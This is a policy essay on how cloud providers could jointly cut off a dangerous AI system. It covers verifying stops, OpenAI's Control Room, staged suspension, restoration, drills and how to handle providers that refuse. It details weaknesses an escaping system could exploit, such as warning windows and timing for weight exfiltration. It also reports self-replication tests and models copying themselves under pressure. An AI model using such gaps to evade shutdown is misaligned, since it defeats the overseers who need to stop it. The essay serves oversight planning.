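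Preserving evidence delays getting the machines back into use. A frozen machine's memory may show what the system was doing and where it had sent copies, but the provider cannot rent out that machine while investigators need it. Saved disks may also contain the dangerous system's weights, so the evidence store needs to be offline. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them and checking the agent's own account of events. It also recommends keeping the logs for a long time. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

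### Confirming the stop

A provider that has sent the stop command doesn't yet know whether the system has stopped. In *AI Kill Switches*, a CSET explainer published on 12 November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji include verification among the questions to answer before anyone orders a shutdown. They also ask who controls each way of stopping the system and how to reach them.

A provider may need hours to check every machine, but the others need to know within minutes whether a copy is still running. The provider could send a first report once its meters show that the listed accelerators are idle, and a second after a fuller search. Sending both to a neutral coordinator would limit how much rivals learn about each other's customers.

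The providers then watch for the system to reappear. A long watch takes more staff time and produces more false alarms as the indicators age, but a patient operator can wait out a short one. OpenAI continuously sweeps its research machines for models started outside its control system, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A cloud company cannot search its customers' work as freely, so it would have to rely on its meters and on reports from other hosts and victims. The first place to look may be a provider that never joined the cut-off.

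### How quickly OpenAI can stop its own models

The most detailed public figures on stopping times come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company announced a system for its research computers on 9 November 2026 that halts a model's output at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop the job.

Each research job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model sends the identifier to Control Room and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from any model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that there is a delay before a stop takes effect because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

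Detecting the problem and deciding to act can take far longer. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that in September's DNS incident, the model received its first outside answer at 9:50 and the monitoring system raised its highest-priority alert at 10:02. A person confirmed the alert at 10:05, but staff did not stop the run until 12:34. OpenAI admitted that the automatic shutdown it expected had not happened and that there was confusion about whether to stop. In the 2 hours and 44 minutes between the first answer and the stop, a 10-gigabit link could have carried 12 terabytes.

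OpenAI's 30-minute rule limits such hesitation, since a run stops if staff cannot clear an alert in that time. Half an hour is still long enough to send the example's weights twice. The monitoring behind the alerts also takes a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The 35 seconds and the 30 minutes are both OpenAI's internal figures. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system or disclosed how often it has used the system and how many of the stops followed false alerts.

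A cloud company could use this design in only some of its services. OpenAI runs the software that produces its models' output, so it can require authorization each time. A provider that only rents out machines has no such checkpoint inside its customers' software, but it could build one into a service like AWS's Bedrock, where it runs the models itself.

Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down or an attacker disables it. This is sensible for research, where a false stop delays an experiment. But if several clouds shared one switch designed this way, an attacker could cut off all their AI customers by breaking it. Separate switches with a common start time avoid that weakness.

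### The cost to other customers

Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may cause more collateral damage. Cutting power to a data centre is much more disruptive than disconnecting one chip. But they accept that a serious incident may justify a more disruptive shutdown, and that stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad measures and more coordination.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made a different objection in a blog post on 23 November. He argued that AI systems need good engineering throughout, with permissions no wider than those of the person using them, and compared shutdown to a car's emergency brake. "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. Garman has a commercial interest in selling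 well-engineered cloud services, and he would prefer not to cut off his largest customers. Still, cars do have emergency brakes, so his comparison supports preparing a cut-off for rare use.

Businesses that build a single model into their daily work would suffer most. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that small companies are more exposed because many depend on the same few models and cannot afford alternatives.

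A stop can also affect customers who don't use the target system. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* reports that on 9 July 2025, engineers made a faulty change to a cluster that mainly handled low-priority work. The cluster also managed some services for paying customers, so one model became less reliable for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search had many more errors for about 35 minutes. A provider that suspends machines in a hurry could easily make the same kind of mistake.

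Outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and several online banking services gave Americans some experience of such disruption, though none was an AI cut-off. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* also describes many websites going offline on purpose in October so that their owners could fix a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language. Those owners judged a short outage better than the risk of an attack. Cloud companies would have to make the same choice for customers they could not consult.

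TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down everything to stop one agent would do more damage than the incident itself, and recommends revoking access to specific systems instead. JetStream Security sells a product for this purpose and claims that it can reversibly stop a single agent while a company's other agents keep working, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). The product needs a map of every agent's permissions and owner, which a cloud company usually won't have for its customers' agents.

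Providers can reduce the harm by suspending in stages. They could first freeze only the jobs that match the indicators, then suspend the rest of the account if the system is still active ten minutes later. But the first stage warns the operator. In the timing example, ten minutes is enough to send three-quarters of the weights, so the providers would have to restrict outbound transfers from the whole account before the first stage. They should also start each stage at the same time, or the operator could move to whichever provider was a stage behind.

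Staging works well when a stolen copy is running in an innocent company's account, where most of the work is plainly legitimate. It works poorly if an intruder controls the developer's administrative accounts, because any part of the account that stays on may help the intruder recover. It also fails if the provider cannot tell the developer's jobs apart. The provider then has to suspend everything at once and limit the harm by restoring innocent work quickly.

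### Restoring innocent customers

Restoration can be slow even when nobody is resisting. At 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 11 December 2024, a faulty internal change made all of OpenAI's services fail or slow down. The company's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, did not fully recover until 7:38 p.m. A cloud company restoring a suspended customer would also have to check that it was not bringing the target system back online.

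Restoring everything at once limits the losses of innocent businesses, but restoring in stages gives investigators a chance to notice the system in a small part of the account before the rest is restored. OpenAI took the cautious approach with its own work after September's incident, resuming training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A cloud provider might first restore the customer databases and websites that people depend on and keep the accelerators off until it had checked them.

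Restoration also requires spare machines. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A provider short of chips would likewise want to rent out a suspended customer's machines, and could then have none to give back if the alarm was false. Holding the machines idle for the first day or two would preserve the evidence and the chance of a quick restart. It would also cost the provider money, which is one more reason for contracts to settle in advance who pays for a mistaken cut-off.

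### Practising the cut-off

The October guidance and the Homeland Security News Wire article both recommend drills for a single organisation. The article proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that agents told to stop have lost access to every system and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because agents that stop when told to individually may behave differently together. Neither source describes a drill among rival cloud providers, although companies may have held one privately.

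A joint exercise could be fairly cheap. An independent organiser would rent machines from each provider under invented company names and run copies of a harmless model on them. It would then send the providers a realistic warning, marked as a drill, and record how many copies each one found, how far apart in time the stops were and how long restoration took. The antitrust risk would be low because no real competitor would lose its computing power. Some of the copies should try to move when the first one stops, since copies that stayed where they were would make the providers look faster than they are.

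The exercise should also measure how long approvals take. GIFCT had rehearsed its protocol but did not activate it quickly after the Buffalo attack, so a drill that starts with everyone already authorised to act could miss the slowest part of the process.

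## What happens if one provider refuses

A joint cut-off will probably not include every provider. How much one holdout matters depends on what the target system can do with the machines it has left, and how to get the holdout to stop depends on why it is still serving the system.

### Four kinds of holdout

An unaware holdout hasn't heard about the cut-off, or doesn't know that the system is among its customers. It earns only ordinary rent from the system and has no wish to protect it, so a phone call with the right indicators may be enough to persuade it to cut the system off. The reseller that briefly reconnected McColo was probably in this position.

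A provider may refuse because it doesn't believe the warning, and its doubts may be justified. If it wrongly suspends a customer, it loses income and perhaps faces a lawsuit. If it waits, it can hope that the other providers have already contained any danger. Better evidence from a source it trusts could persuade it that the warning is true, while threats would only give it a reason to comply.

A profit-seeking provider that refuses does so to keep the revenue, whether or not it believes the warning. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) puts the rent for two Nvidia H100 accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, a stolen copy running on 64 H100s would bring in about $3,800 to $6,100 a day, which is hardly worth the risk of a criminal investigation. A customer using 5,000 H100s would bring in $300,000 to $480,000 a day. A major developer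 brings in far more. Anthropic's AWS contract alone averages nearly $30 million a day.

Those sums could also rise during a cut-off, because a customer with nowhere else to go will pay more. However, a provider whose machines are all rented out has to evict another customer to make room, so it gains only the difference between what the two pay. The temptation to refuse is therefore greatest when a provider has idle machines and the cut-off is aimed at a large developer that disputes the danger.

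The last kind of holdout is a provider whose government prevents it from joining or protects it when it refuses. The government might itself be using the system, or might suspect that a foreign warning is a trick to damage its industry. The provider may privately want to stop, but it has more to fear from its own government than from foreign companies.

### When one surviving copy is enough

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a situation that fits the most pessimistic view of holdouts. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them, in cases where only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Economists usually assume instead that contributions add up. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the smallest-contribution rule as X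 = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what the community gets.

A cut-off fails if even one provider refuses, however many others stop the system. Suppose each provider joins with a probability of 95%, independently of the rest. The probability that all n providers join is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten providers and about 8% for fifty. For a 95% chance that all fifty join, each would need a probability of about 99.9%.

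It is unrealistic to assume that providers would decide independently, because they would be reacting to the same events. A court order or convincing evidence would make nearly all of them join, while a disputed alarm would make many of them hesitate together. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine alarms in ten are convincing and each provider joins those with a probability of 99%, while for the tenth alarm the probability is 59%. The average is still 95%, but all ten providers would join about 81% of the time and all fifty about 54%, much more often than if they decided independently. A disputed alarm would almost never get all of them to join, and even a convincing one would fail to get all fifty about four times in ten.

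The weakest-link rule also discourages people from leaving the work to others, as they are tempted to do with an ordinary public good, because each person has a veto over the result. Hirshleifer concluded that this considerably reduces the usual shortfall in contributions, and thought it helped explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with participants who chose in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

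A provider has no incentive to join a shutdown if it expects another to refuse. AWS might give up $30 million a day to stop a dangerous system, but not if it thinks a GPU cloud will keep the system running. A rumour that one provider will refuse could therefore lead several others to refuse. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link goods when each participant knows its own costs but not the others'. They found that several stable outcomes are possible even if the participants start out alike, and that the best of these is still inefficient.

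No cloud company knows what a cut-off would cost its rivals, so none can be sure the others will go through with it. They could reassure each other by promising to act, but those promises would be evidence of an agreement under antitrust law. A government order avoids that problem because it gives each provider a reason to expect the others to comply without any promises between them.

### When the number of copies matters

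The capacity model measures how much computing power the system has left. If one copy needs 64 accelerators, a holdout with 5,000 can run 78 copies. If the system was running 1,000 copies before the cut-off, it has lost 92% of them, but under the weakest-link model the cut-off is still a complete failure.

The system can run 78 copies only if the holdout gives it every machine. If 96% of the holdout's accelerators are already rented to other customers, 200 are free, which is enough for three copies. A profit-seeking holdout might evict customers to make room, but an unaware one has no reason to.

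The size of a copy matters just as much. Some of the models that Air and colleagues tested run on a single accelerator, so 5,000 accelerators could hold 5,000 copies of such a model. One copy can also answer many requests at once, so it can power many agents. A system cut to 78 copies might still run thousands of agents, although each would probably be slower if they all shared the same machines.

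Which model is the better guide depends on the harm that the providers are trying to prevent.

| Harm | Copies needed | What a small holdout leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving in order to spread again later | One | Nearly all of the danger |
| Giving a criminal the missing knowledge for a weapon | One | Nearly all of the danger |
| Breaking into one important target | One or a few | Much of the danger |
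| Attacking thousands of organisations before they can repair their systems | Many | A slower attack that defenders have more time to stop |
| Fraud or propaganda tailored to millions of people | Many | A smaller campaign |
| Running a large research programme to improve itself | Probably many | Slower progress |

Most real cut-offs would fall somewhere between the two models. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, considers "weaker-link" goods, which lie between the weakest-link rule and simple addition because every contribution helps but the smallest ones matter most. These goods have a single equilibrium, so contributors are less likely to get stuck in a bad outcome merely because each expects the others to fail. Providers that believe a partial cut-off has some value therefore have a reason to go ahead even if they suspect another will refuse.

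### Whether an AI system could use a holdout

A thief who controls the system can rent machines from the provider that refuses, so the system needs no special ability. A system acting by itself has to find that provider, pay or deceive it, install a working copy of itself and keep that copy running.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models on parts of this process. Its tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto new machines, and staying there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

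AISI adds that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. If a provider refused to terminate existing copies, the system could avoid the hardest steps.

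Identity checks also used to be an obstacle. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the tests, found that models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. A holdout without these checks would have been a much easier host. It is unclear how much newer models still struggle with them.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence at once. They told models to break into another machine and install a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while its GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts.

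These models were copying Qwen, a model with publicly available weights, because they had no access to their own weights. The results therefore do not show that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer. But one small version of Qwen copied itself in a third of its attempts. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The four machines were in four countries on three continents.

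The researchers made the task easy by giving each target one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and by telling the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the experiment is probably finding suitable machines, because few servers on the public internet have the right chips. A provider that refused to shut down would remove much of that difficulty by offering suitable machines for rent. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control on its own.

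Anthropic published similar experiments on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (learned numbers) could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete them all in sequence. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, although the copies would probably spread slowly.

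Anthropic was referring to copies that run on poorly secured household devices, such as television boxes. A cloud cut-off would miss them even if every provider joined. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

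The experiments provide some of the evidence that John Thickstun, the sceptical Cornell computer scientist in Gulf News, wanted to see, but for much smaller models than he was discussing. His argument about hardware still applies to the largest systems, where a provider with thousands of accelerators could make a real difference by refusing.

All of this concerns what models can do when asked. By late 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to suitable machines. The setting was artificial, but a model facing shutdown would also be under pressure.

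### How to put pressure on a holdout

Information or evidence may be enough to persuade a provider that is unaware of the danger or doubts it. If a provider understands the danger and still refuses, outsiders need other forms of pressure. The speeds in the table are estimates that assume whoever applies the pressure already has the evidence they need.

| Source of pressure | Likely speed | Best suited to | Main weakness |
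|---|---|---|---|
| Network carriers | Hours | A small host with few connections | The machines keep running, and innocent customers lose service |
| Payment firms | Days to weeks | A host that depends on card payments | The customer may have paid in advance or have other ways to pay |
| Hardware suppliers | Months, though a threat may work sooner | A GPU cloud that wants to expand | Installed chips keep working |
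| Sanctions | Hours to days to announce, weeks or more to work | A host that needs foreign banks and customers | The host may hear of them early and change its name |
| Diplomacy | Hours to months | A host that its government protects | The other government has to believe the warning |

Network carriers can probably act quickest against a provider that refuses. A system without a connection cannot attack anyone over the internet, receive orders or send its weights elsewhere, so disconnecting the host achieves much of what a shutdown would. It also takes all the host's other customers offline. A carrier might accept this for a small company with a bad reputation, but it would be far more reluctant to disconnect a hyperscaler, which has many connections and many innocent customers.

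Payment firms can make it unprofitable to serve the system, but a provider that bills monthly would not notice the missing money for weeks. Nvidia and other chip makers can refuse to sell new accelerators to a holdout. This would not affect the 5,000 it already has, but a young GPU cloud needs each new generation of chips to stay in business, so it might give in at once to protect its next order.

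Sanctions have the best-documented record, and it is a poor one. Stark Industries was a web host that the EU accused of enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* traces how the company prepared for the sanctions:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10 April | Stark begins moving its Russian infrastructure to another company |
| 8 May | The press reports from a leaked document that the EU plans to sanction Stark's founders |
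| 13 May | A new organisation appears in the internet address registry under the name of Stark's parent company |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and its two founders, but not the parent company |
| 29 May | The parent company announces that it has become THE.Hosting |

Recorded Future, a security company, judged the EU sanctions on the hosting company Stark Industries "largely ineffective" because its services continued with no lasting disruption. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) also reports that the founders had about 12 days' notice and moved much of the company's address space to a new organisation.

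The United States imposed broader sanctions that July on Aeza Group, a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that sells servers to criminals and helps them resist the police. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the sanctions also covered two affiliated companies and four of Aeza's leaders. The security company Silent Push still detected Aeza moving its infrastructure afterwards. Nearly five months before the Aeza sanctions, the Treasury had sanctioned another Russian host, Zservers, for helping ransomware gangs, as The Hacker News' *Russian Bulletproof Hosting* (2025) recounts, but this evidently did not deter Aeza.

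A GPU cloud would find it harder than Stark did to evade sanctions. Stark kept going largely by reassigning blocks of internet addresses from one company to another, but a GPU cloud relies on thousands of accelerators in a building with a large power supply, and these stay where they are when the company's name changes. A GPU cloud also tends to have lenders, well-known customers and an American chip supplier, who would all take sanctions seriously. But a change of ownership could still give a provider that refuses several more days while lawyers worked out whether the sanctions applied to the new company, and that may be enough time for the system.

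Diplomacy is the only realistic way to reach a provider that a powerful government protects. That government could order the provider to stop within hours, but persuading it to do so may take much longer, particularly if it suspects that the warning serves American commercial interests. It would be more likely to agree if its own experts could examine the evidence and if the country asking had already stopped the system on its own machines. The US–China incident channel might carry such a request, but nobody has tested it in a case like this.

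Buying out the holdout may be faster than punishing it. At the rental prices above, a government could rent all 5,000 accelerators for less than half a million dollars a day and leave them idle. Even several times that price would be small compared with the damage from a serious cyberattack. But other providers would learn that they can make money by refusing. The government could limit that by offering every provider the same fixed compensation in advance, including those that join at once.

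The antitrust risk depends on who applies the pressure. If rival clouds asked carriers and chip makers to punish a holdout, they would be extending their boycott to a second company, much as the dressmakers' Guild did with uncooperative shops. Pressure from a government, or from a carrier acting on its own judgement, would carry much less risk.

### Whether to go ahead without the holdout

Supporters of a partial cut-off can argue that if harm is proportional to the number of copies, immediately cutting the 1,000 copies in the earlier example to 78 prevents 92% of it. Hospitals and power companies gain time to repair their systems, and investigators can concentrate on one host instead of ten. The operator loses its spare capacity, so any further failure disrupts it more. Waiting for every provider to agree would also let the least responsible one block a measure that protects everyone else.

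Opponents would reply that a partial cut-off alerts the operator, which can then hide the surviving copies better, send the weights to new places and prepare for the next attempt. It will also look for hosts that ask fewer questions, keep fewer records and ignore warnings. A competent security team could at least watch the system's traffic while it was at AWS or Google, but afterwards it might be somewhere nobody can see it. The innocent businesses that shared its accounts would have lost service for little benefit.

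If the providers could persuade the holdout to join by waiting one day, the 1,000 copies running in the meantime would do 1,000 copy-days of harm. Acting immediately without the holdout would leave 78 copies running, adding 78 copy-days of harm for each day they survive. A partial cut-off is therefore better unless the warning it gives those copies helps them survive for more than about 13 days.

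Waiting for the holdout can be better if one copy can do all the damage, because the danger then lasts as long as any copy survives, however few remain. A complete cut-off after a day's wait would end the danger then, while acting early might let a forewarned copy survive for weeks. But waiting helps only if the holdout is likely to join and no copy does its damage in the meantime. If the holdout will never agree, delay gives the system more time on every provider's machines.

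The other providers could give a provider that refuses a short deadline, then go ahead with the shutdown without it if it still refuses. The deadline should be shorter for a stolen copy in a thief's account than for a disputed commercial model, because shutting it down by mistake would harm fewer people. Until the deadline, the other providers can quietly refuse the system extra capacity and limit how much data leaves its accounts.

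They can also ask the holdout for less than a full stop. A doubtful provider might reject a suspension but agree to keep the system on its present machines, save its logs and accept no new accounts that match the indicators. If the system has three copies there, that agreement would keep it at three instead of letting it grow to 78. The provider could also see whether the system tries to break the limits, which may be the evidence it was waiting for.
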